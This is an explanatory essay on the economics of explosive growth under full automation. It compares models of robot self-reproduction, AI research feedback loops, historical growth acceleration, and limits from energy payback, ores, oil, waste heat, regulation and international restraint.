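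*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses growth models to argue that the slowest task to improve sets the growth rate in the long run, but that automating most of the others can still cause a temporary burst of explosive growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies checking machines' work as the last bottleneck, and warns that the final 1% of human oversight would hold back growth even if AI did the other 99%. By Binder's arithmetic, though, output could grow up to a hundredfold before that limit applied, provided enough people could learn to do the checking.

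### Physical output and GDP

Binder forecasts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which can grow at a very different rate. To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. When a good becomes very cheap, its share can shrink so much that producing more of it adds little to GDP growth.

Suppose physical goods initially make up a third of spending and services that need people make up the rest. Output of goods doubles every year, while output of services stays the same. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

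| Year | Output of physical goods | Their share of spending | Real GDP | GDP growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% | 100 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 11% | 133 | 11% |
| 3 | 8 | 6% | 141 | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | 3% | 145 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 2% | 148 | 2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05% | 150 | Almost zero |

After ten years the economy makes about a thousand times as many goods, but GDP is only 50% higher. Both figures are right, because GDP depends on what people will pay for. A family with ten cars has little use for an eleventh but may still struggle to find a nurse. Physical output is a better guide than GDP to how many drones or power stations a country could build.

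The example assumes that households buy all the goods. In Binder's economy, most output goes into more machines and factories, which count towards GDP as investment. If goods whose output doubled every year stayed at 60% of spending, they alone would raise GDP by about 50% a year. Measured GDP would therefore also grow very fast during the investment boom, but would fall behind physical output once people mostly wanted services that only other people could provide.

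Some of the dispute therefore arises because the two sides are measuring different things. Binder agrees that the cost disease is real and that human services would become expensive compared with goods, but he argues that this does not slow the production of machines. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this case. It has a single kind of output, used for consumption, investment and research, so a kindergarten teacher's work is as essential to building a factory as a welder's.

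The disagreement is real where making the machines requires human work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, comforting a patient with dementia and rewiring a renovated building. The first two would limit how much better off people became, but would not stop factories from multiplying. Wiring would stop them, because every new factory needs it. If mining, construction and machine building can do without people, physical output could double quickly even if consumption grew only modestly. Otherwise, the tasks that still need people would slow both physical output and GDP.

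## What would make growth keep accelerating

With fixed technology, a robot economy would grow at a constant rate, even if it doubled every year. Each machine would build the same number of machines a year however many already existed, so the tenth doubling would take as long as the first. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a constant growth rate if robot technology stands still and resources do not run short. In the formula growth = sA − d, s is the share of output reinvested, A is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Raising s or lowering d increases growth, but s cannot exceed 100% and d cannot fall below zero, so growth can keep accelerating only if A keeps rising.

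The growth rate could rise for a while and then level off. In Binder's model of the transition, the second doubling is much quicker than the first because the economy is still building up its machine industry, and growth then settles at its maximum rate. Spreading best practice also raises growth only up to a limit, which was 36% a year in the earlier example with 80% of output reinvested. Beyond that limit, only new knowledge can raise A, and producers gain that knowledge through experience or research.

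### Machines that get cheaper with experience

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways of making a product as they make more of it. On an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If every doubling cuts the cost of machines by 20%, their cost halves after about 3.1 doublings. The same spending then buys twice as many machines, so the growth rate doubles too. When cumulative output grows in step with the economy:

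growth = starting growth × (size of economy / starting size)^0.32

Suppose growth starts at 50% a year, owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. The first doubling takes 1.24 years, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. These times add up to 6.2 years, even though there are infinitely many of them, so the equation has the economy reach infinite size after 6.2 years. The general rule is simple:

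time to infinity = doublings needed to double the growth rate / starting growth rate

The table also shows what happens if a tenth of the original cost is material and energy that no amount of experience can save.

| Doublings so far | Size of economy | Years taken, no limit on savings | Growth rate | Years taken, a tenth of the cost is fixed | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
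| 3 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 million | 6.1 | 43 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 6.2 | 404 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The two versions are almost the same for the first few doublings. With a floor on cost, though, growth accelerates only temporarily and can never exceed 5.0 per year, a doubling every seven weeks.

Construction lags also prevent the stock of machines from becoming infinite in finite time. If each machine takes half a year to build and install, every machine that starts work in the next six months is already under construction. Today's finite stock can only have begun building a finite number of machines, so the stock in six months will also be finite, and the same is true of every later half-year. Lags also weaken the effect of lower costs, so machines that cost a thousandth as much would make this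 economy grow only twenty times faster. Better methods might shorten the lags too, but the stock could become infinite in finite time only if the lags shrank towards zero.

The equation is also too optimistic about the early years, because it ignores everything people have already made. An economy that has grown by 3% a year for a long time has produced about 33 times its current yearly output in total. If growth then jumps to 50%, this cumulative output takes more than five years to double, and by then yearly output has doubled about four times. The first 20% saving would therefore arrive years later than the table implies. Humanoid robots would get cheaper sooner, because manufacturers have made so few of them, whereas steel and concrete have been produced for much longer. But robots would be a small part of the capital stock.

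The steepness of the curve matters just as much. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before cost halves. The estimates range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, with 3 for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. For robots, the only estimate they found was one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the number of robots starts out growing at 50% a year, the rule above implies that it would reach infinity in two to ten years.

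These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The figures for chips and for the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who studied research effort. Applying them to production assumes that research grows as fast as output. Ordinary experience curves might also overstate how much a sudden rush of production would save, because production and technology have usually advanced together, and some of the fall in cost may be due to research that would have happened anyway.

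Davidson and Hadshar do not expect infinite growth either. They suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves that fast, but they do not have to build heavy industry, such as steelworks, to do it.

### When machines also do the research

An economy with plenty of machine workers could assign many of them to research. Economists describe the result with an idea production function, which relates technical progress to research effort. A common version is:

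growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. If φ is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows. If research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as research effort.

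Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a λ/φ of about 0.32 for the American economy. If λ is 1, the equation has the same form as an experience curve, with cumulative research in place of cumulative output. Technology then improves by 25% each time cumulative research doubles, equivalent to a 20% cut in cost.

Machine researchers add a feedback loop, since better technology can produce more research effort. If the number of machines is fixed and research effort rises in proportion to A, doubling A also doubles research effort. But keeping progress at the same rate would then take 8.6 times as much research, so progress slows down. The loop can sustain acceleration by itself only if λ/φ is greater than 1, and here it is 0.32.

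Erdil and Besiroglu get a different answer because they also let the economy build more machines. Their production function is Y = A × K^β, where K includes the machines that do the work. Growth accelerates if:

λ/φ + β > 1

β is usually 1, because a second set of identical factories can produce as much as the first. Doubling all the machines then doubles output directly, and the extra research eventually adds another 25%. Output grows by more than inputs do, which economists call increasing returns to scale. A bigger economy can therefore build machines faster relative to its size, so growth speeds up.

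Erdil and Besiroglu stress that the condition holds even when β is as low as 0.68. At that value, doubling the machines raises output by only 60%, perhaps because land or minerals are scarce. Acceleration therefore looks hard to avoid, but the condition does not determine how quickly it happens. The growth rate doubles after about three doublings of output when β is 1, but only after dozens when β is 0.7, and an economy would probably run into some other limit long before then.

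Both exponents also come from an economy where research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that unknown bottlenecks might appear soon after machines replace workers, and they call their evidence moderately strong.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies one such bottleneck. In Trammell's example, engineers improving a robot factory have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it, so they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team. This limit is missing from the standard equation, in which technology can advance at any speed, given enough researchers.

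If a project needs 100 days of work, and 10 of those days are tests that must be run one after another, even an unlimited number of researchers can finish it at most ten times faster. Better simulators could allow more tests at once, and faster chips could shorten each one. Trammell calls such improvements parallelisation technology. If this technology improves as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion could take longer, and if it improves slowly enough, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

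Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. Machine researchers can share everything they know straight away, which might let far more of them work together than humans can. He also expects them to develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelisation technology can improve.

### How strong the loop in AI research is now

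Researchers have tried hardest to measure the research loop in AI, where better software can help write the next version. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how progress in one field speeds up research in others, and how higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

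Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. Suppose, as an invented example, that making software 10% better speeds up further work on software by 7% and on chips by 5%, and that making chips 10% better speeds up further work on chips by 5% and on software by 4%. Either field alone would slow down, because a field keeps accelerating on its own only if a 10% improvement speeds up further work in it by more than 10%. As a fraction of that 10%, software falls short by 0.3 and chips by 0.5, which multiply to 0.15. On the same scale, the links between the fields are 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.20. Since 0.20 is larger than 0.15, the two fields together keep accelerating. If each link were half as strong, the product would be 0.05 and progress would slow down.

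In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that machines do all software research and 5% of research in other fields. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks quickly enough. As with the experience curve, an infinite value at the singularity is a sign that the model has left something out. Still, the simulation suggests that acceleration could begin well before machines do most research outside software.

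Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more human researchers or more computing power. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

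The return to research is how fast algorithms have improved relative to how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

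At a return of 1, research effort has to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient, or progress will slow. The extra 4.5 points would double research effort if each point made AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at around 9%, so research effort rises by only about half. On their test, the loop's strength is about 0.6, and it needs to be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. They conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating in this way, but think the loop has been getting stronger.

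The 9% figure is based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey typically claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while the AI company Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models. A worker's total gain from AI also differs from the gain from one more point of ability.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the present 9% would be enough. With the lowest estimate they cite for the largest models, 2.5 times a year, it rises to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research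 computing used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The central estimate suggests that the loop is still too weak, but the available data cannot rule out that it is already strong enough.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill are similarly cautious in a research note published in 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

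A feedback loop that starts an acceleration may become too weak to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, because AI will improve some algorithms much more than others. If training a model consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total computing falls by only about half. Almost all further savings must then come from the other step. Some algorithms also have limited room to improve. A program that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that.

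An acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI can test a faster algorithm in minutes, but a cheaper way to build a power station has to be tried on a real one. Software could therefore improve faster and faster while A hardly changed in steelworks and mines.

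More capable AI earns more, and firms can spend the income on chips, data and experiments, which creates a slower but broader feedback loop. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Hadshar's work, estimates that once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress. It puts the chance at about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but they suggest that the case for acceleration depends less on software than the phrase "intelligence explosion" might imply.

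### Has growth accelerated before?

Population growth sped up for much of human history, and Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers an explanation much like the loops above. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, reduces it to two assumptions: more people have more ideas, and better technology allows more people to survive, because population growth quickly uses up any gain in income. One person using an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so a larger population benefits from all the extra ideas.

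Kremer's model predicts that, for most of history, the population growth rate was proportional to the size of the population, so twice as many people meant growth twice as fast. Rough estimates of world population fit this prediction well.

| Period | Population at start | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
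| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |

Growth clearly rose, but unevenly. It was slower in the first millennium AD than in the previous thousand years, even though the population was more than three times as large. From the Middle Ages to the late nineteenth century, growth rose ninefold while population rose about fivefold.

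Kremer also compared societies isolated from one another, such as those in the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania after rising seas separated them. The societies that started with more people had faster technical change and population growth. This test avoids some problems with world totals, but there are few such societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

A population that followed Kremer's rule forever would become infinite within a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to past population data, and their curve reaches infinity in November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

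Erdil and Besiroglu think this break supports their model. If growth in ideas depends on growth in the number of researchers, output should stop accelerating when population growth slows, as it did in the later twentieth century. Long-run growth should also be of the same order as the fastest population growth, perhaps 3% a year, and they find that it was. Machines that can do research would restore the earlier feedback loop, because an economy could again use extra output to add researchers, human or machine. This reading of history is coherent, but several theories predict slow growth when population growth is slow, and Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to accounts based on culture and institutions.

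The ancient data are a weak foundation for any of these theories. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and estimates of output are even less reliable. De Long, whose figures are among the most widely used, calculated early income partly from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950, so his income series is not independent evidence that income and population accelerated together. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that the evidence does not support a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. But growth would still keep accelerating if its rate rose with only the cube root of the economy's size.

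Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. According to his IEEE Spectrum article, each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before, and the change took less time than output had taken to double in the old era. Output doubled about nine times in the hunter-gatherer era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era. Hanson suggests another jump might be due.

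If the growth rate again rose by a factor of 60 to 250, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which does not match his factors. He counts between two and four earlier jumps, depending on whether the series includes the growth of animal brains and of the universe. With so few cases, the next factor could easily fall outside the range of 60 to 250.

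In Kremer's model, the growth rate keeps rising as long as more output means more minds, but in Hanson's account a jump leads to a new constant rate. Growth also settles at a constant rate when machines supply the labour but technology stands still. Hanson attributes the jumps to previously blocked feedback loops. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, however, he points out that the economy must contain millions of possible loops, while only about five large jumps have occurred. A plausible story about a loop is therefore weak evidence that it will transform growth. Hanson applies this argument to self-improving AI, which he considers less likely to cause the next jump than factories that produce their own labour.

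The historical data cannot settle this disagreement, because a smooth curve and a series of steps look much alike when the estimates are centuries apart and could be wrong by half.

### Why better technology has not made industry copy itself faster

Past technical progress is a poor guide to how fast A would rise, because much of it saved labour by using more machinery. That is why Binder's maximum self-reproduction rate fell between 1947 and 2017 even as American workers became far more productive.

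Jones and Tonetti nevertheless found that machines got much better at their tasks. Both findings can be true because machines also took on more tasks. Suppose a product needs ten tasks and machines do three of them, using one unit of capital for each, so the product takes three units. Later, machines need only half a unit for each task but do eight of them, so the product takes four. Machines have become twice as good at every task they do, yet output per unit of capital has fallen by a quarter.

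Once machines do all ten tasks, they have none left to take over. The product then needs five units of capital, and making the machines twice as good again cuts this to 2.5. Output per unit of capital doubles, and so does the growth rate before subtracting wear. Improvements that used to go into replacing workers would now make the whole economy grow faster.

Growth would still not accelerate rapidly if technology kept improving at its past pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks by roughly 3.5% a year since 1950. If A rose at that pace under full automation, the growth rate would take about twenty years to double. An economy that started by doubling every year would have doubled well over twenty times by then, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's one to five doublings.

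A could rise faster because research effort might grow with the economy and because firms would have a new reason to save capital. While workers were expensive, engineers could often cut costs more by saving labour than by saving equipment. If robots were cheap, equipment and materials would make up most of the cost, so engineers would concentrate on saving those. Nobody knows how much capital they could save, because no economy has ever had so little reason to save labour.

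## Energy, materials and policy as limits on repeated doubling

However much capital engineers saved, building machines would still take energy, and so would building the power stations to supply it. An economy that kept doubling would also need more and more metal and land, and governments would have to permit the construction.

### Energy payback time

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) of energy to make and delivers 10 MJ a day repays that energy in ten days, which is its energy payback time. If all its output went into making more panels, the stock of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day. In general:

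maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 times the energy payback time, or about seven days here. Even if robots and factories were free, it would not be shorter, because the existing panels cannot supply the energy to build new ones any faster.

In the fourth part of his series, Binder applies this limit to an economy in which robots do all the work, factories run around the clock and nobody builds anything solely for workers. With fossil fuels and the American methods of 2017, its maximum self-reproduction rate is 1.15 a year, so it doubles in about seven months. If it ran entirely on electricity from solar farms like today's, the rate would be 0.48 and doubling would take 17 months. Power generation would then have a payback time of 1.6 years, which by itself caps growth at 0.64 a year. The rates of 1.15 and 0.48 leave out consumption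 and construction delays. In his article for general readers, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass protects them from the weather. Durable equipment is worth little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts on average, or 3.5 MJ a day. It therefore generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Adding cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line raises this time to 10.4 days for the whole system.

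The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Fast growth makes this burden heavier, because a young factory has made few panels over which to spread the energy that went into it. Binder therefore lets the payback time rise with the growth rate:

growth × (a + b × growth) = 1

For the 1,000 km system, a is 10.4 days and b is 154 square days, which gives growth of about 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain, Binder's shortest doubling times range from about ten days to a month.

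Several parts of this system are undemonstrated:

- The panels absorb light with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal. Laboratory cells of this kind have reached an efficiency of 28%, but nobody makes them on a large scale. Binder assumes that complete panels would reach 25% and survive a year outdoors.
- The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again. One of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a year is 8,760 hours. This is a smaller problem, because simpler catalysts would reduce the share of stored energy recovered only from about 55% to 50%.
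- The AI model Claude designed the lightweight factories, and nobody has built one. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, the system would double in 32 days.

Even if all of this worked, the calculation would show only that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to multiply, because their supply chains are longer. In his 2017 tables, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. If other industries held the economy to one doubling a year, panels that lasted a year would be a poor choice, because half of each year's production would go to replacing failed panels.

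Payback times also limit how far growth could accelerate. Making a material from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, which no invention can reduce. If every material in the 1,000 km system took only that minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum.

### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take roughly that much again. Miners have used up many of the richest deposits, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content means processing twice as much rock for each ton of metal, with about twice the machinery. The table gives Binder's estimates.

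| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock rather than in separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times the size of today's, with the same patterns of copper use, would need about 7 billion more tons of copper. Geologists estimate that all deposits, including undiscovered ones, hold 5 to 6 billion tons.

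Such an economy would have to replace copper, and aluminium can do so in most electrical equipment. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much and, on Binder's figures, takes about the same energy to produce. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. The extra bulk would matter in robot design, but it would not prevent factories from being built.

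Mining is only about 1% of output, so making it more expensive has little effect on growth. If metal mines needed two to three times as much capital, Binder's growth rate with round-the-clock factories would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Rarer elements could still limit particular designs. His perovskite panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts (trillion watts), about five times the world's present energy use. Seawater contains more iodine, but panels on that scale would probably have to do without caesium.

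Oil would run short sooner than any major metal. Binder puts the remaining recoverable oil at 1.5 trillion barrels and estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion. Quadrupling the economy means adding three more economies of the present size, which would use all 1.5 trillion barrels and leave none for vehicles and chemicals during the expansion. When Binder includes those uses, each addition takes 700 billion to a trillion barrels, and the oil runs out when the economy is 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

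*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a much larger estimate of 6.2 trillion barrels. At the same rate of use, this much oil would support an economy seven to ten times the present size. Four times as much oil therefore allows only about one and a half more doublings.

Natural gas would become scarce when the economy reached about eight to ten times its present size, and coal much later. Carbon emissions are the tighter limit. If fuel use doubled every year for five years, the economy would burn as much in those five years as in 45 years at today's rate. In the next five years it would burn 32 times that amount. Avoiding severe climate change would require a switch to solar or nuclear power within a few doublings. Most of the expansion would then happen at the slower solar growth rate, unless something like Binder's short-lived panels worked.

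### How many doublings fit on Earth

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun, so energy use could double between twelve and thirteen times before matching it. Erdil and Besiroglu find room for only about ten doublings because their figure for present energy use is twice as high and their figure for incoming sunlight is a quarter as large.

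Land would run out earlier if the energy came from panels on the ground. Covering every continent with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present use. That would allow eight doublings but leave no land for farms, forests or towns. Covering a tenth of the land would allow about five. Output could double somewhat more times than energy use, because electric motors need only about a third as much energy as engines for the same work, but this would add at most one and a half doublings.

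Waste heat sets a limit even if fuel is unlimited, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the present amount at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts, so waste heat would match them after six doublings. Their simple formula for the warming is:

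warming = 288 °C × [(1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

The 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature measured from absolute zero, and absorbed sunlight averages about 238 watts per square metre.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use relative to today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 times | 2.6 | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 256 times | 10 | 3 °C |
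| 10 | 1,024 times | 41 | 12 °C |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 164 | 40 °C |

These figures are probably a little low. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on a forecast for industrial regions, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Greenhouse gases would add further warming.

The table covers fossil, nuclear and fusion energy, which add heat that would otherwise have stayed locked in the fuel. Solar panels usually add heat too, because they are darker than the ground they cover. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are therefore not quite right to call solar power thermodynamically safe on the grounds that it only redirects heat that the sun already supplies. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight. Binder's panels deliver about 20% of the sunlight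 as electricity, so the heat they added would about equal the electricity they supplied. Panels on dark ground would add less.

Waste heat would limit growth on Earth long before fuel ran out. After eight doublings, this heat alone would warm the Earth by about 3 °C, so the practical limit is probably between six and eight doublings. The deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds enough energy for about 34.

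### Limits on speed and limits on the total

Payback time limits how fast an economy can grow from the first day. Land and heat limit how large it can become, and they hardly affect the growth rate until the economy gets close to the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith express the second kind of limit in a simple equation:

time until the limit = constant / growth rate

The number of years it takes to reach a limit is a constant divided by the annual growth rate. The constant is 0.69 times the number of doublings available, or 5.5 for eight doublings. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate eight doublings would take 260 years. They would take 37 years at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, and under 12 years at Binder's solar rate of 0.48. A limit that seems remote today could therefore be reached within a decade or so of full automation.

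Moving industry into space would raise the limit without removing it. Collecting all of the sun's light would allow about 44 doublings from today's energy use. After that, an economy would have to spread to other stars to keep growing. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth.

### Does thermodynamics rule out explosive growth?

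Some critics think physical limits would prevent explosive growth altogether. In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), the economist Herrmann-Pillath argues that the heat from computing would prevent AI from causing such growth. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and real computers use far more. He suspects that large language models are especially wasteful and expects efficiency gains to lead people to compute more. He also doubts that AI could solve the problem, because finding the most efficient design is probably beyond what any computer can calculate.

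Herrmann-Pillath gives no figure for the limit, but Binder's assumptions allow a rough test. If controlling a robot takes as much computing as his central estimate for the human brain, each robot would use about 0.4 kilowatts for computing on today's chips and another 1 kilowatt for its body. Ten billion robots would need 14 terawatts, less than the world uses now. Working around the clock, they could do the work of about 40 billion people. The energy needed to run the robots would therefore not stop the first few doublings.

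The result depends on the computing estimate. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, 14 terawatts would run only about 340 million robots, and the objection would be much stronger. The argument about the most efficient design is weaker, because engineers have made chips more efficient for decades without knowing what the best possible chip would be. Herrmann-Pillath is right that growth in the use of energy and materials has to end, but his argument does not rule out very fast growth before then.

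Zhu and Zhu expect heat to be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. If energy use keeps growing at 2.1% a year, waste heat will take almost 200 years to match the present effect of greenhouse gases. Heat could therefore become the main bottleneck within decades only if growth were already explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely (a probability of 10% to 33%) that land, energy or slow investment would block explosive growth, which they define as growth of more than 30% a year. They started from a cruder estimate of 40%, based on how often such bottlenecks have appeared in the past. They lowered it because doubling labour and capital seems to raise output by far more than the 60% needed for growth to accelerate, and because rapidly adding AI workers could cause explosive growth for a while even with such a bottleneck.

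### Permits, safety rules and public resistance

Ordinary regulation could slow an automated economy without anyone deciding to stop it. If permits took three years and output doubled every year, regulators would always be reviewing plans for seven times the existing capacity. Firms could apply early, but the agencies would have to grow as fast as output.

Inspections after construction would slow growth more directly, because finished machines would stand idle. In the earlier two-industry example, growth was 0.34 a year with a half-year installation delay. Adding a year of inspections would lower it to about 0.25 and lengthen the doubling time from 2.0 years to 2.7.

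Safety rules could also keep people in jobs that machines could do. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of requiring human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals. In their model, if tasks were hard to substitute for one another, output could rise only eightfold if people had to keep a quarter of them, and 89-fold if people had to keep one in twenty. A rule for courts would hardly affect steelmaking, but requiring an engineer to approve every new factory could limit the whole expansion.

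Mines, power lines and factories need land, and the people who live nearby can object. Public resistance might therefore slow physical growth more than it slowed AI itself, since software can spread without neighbours noticing. The effect might be strongest in countries where courts and local councils can block construction. Governments could override these objections, as many have in wartime.

### Could countries agree to hold back?

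Binder argues that deliberate restraint would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and much of that could be weapons. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting.

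Under the earlier formula for an automated sector that starts small, the sector would match the old economy after about 4.5 years if 13% of the whole economy's output were invested. If only a country with 1% of world output invested that share, this would take about 12 years. Restraint by the other 99% of the world economy would therefore delay this by about seven and a half years. The delay could be much longer if the other countries also refused to sell the investing country ore, machines and advanced chips.

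Countries have held back from some technologies. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for decades after the 1970s, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, and there is no credible report that anyone has done it. But these technologies were easy to give up. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal and gas, and a country that cloned people would gain no obvious military or economic advantage. Restraint on nuclear power was also far from universal. France kept its reactors, and China has built many more.

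Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear power, because countries that refuse AI could fall behind their rivals. They point out that arms control has been imperfect and has not stopped weapons from spreading. It has still limited the spread a good deal, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test. But the same degree of success in restricting AI would not prevent explosive growth, because one large country with an automated industry could be enough to start it.

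Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Britain, which tried during the Industrial Revolution to stop skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. The policy failed, and Britain had repealed it by the 1840s. This is good evidence that a leading country struggles to keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about whether countries could agree not to use one, because Britain was using the machines at home and its rivals had never agreed to do without them.

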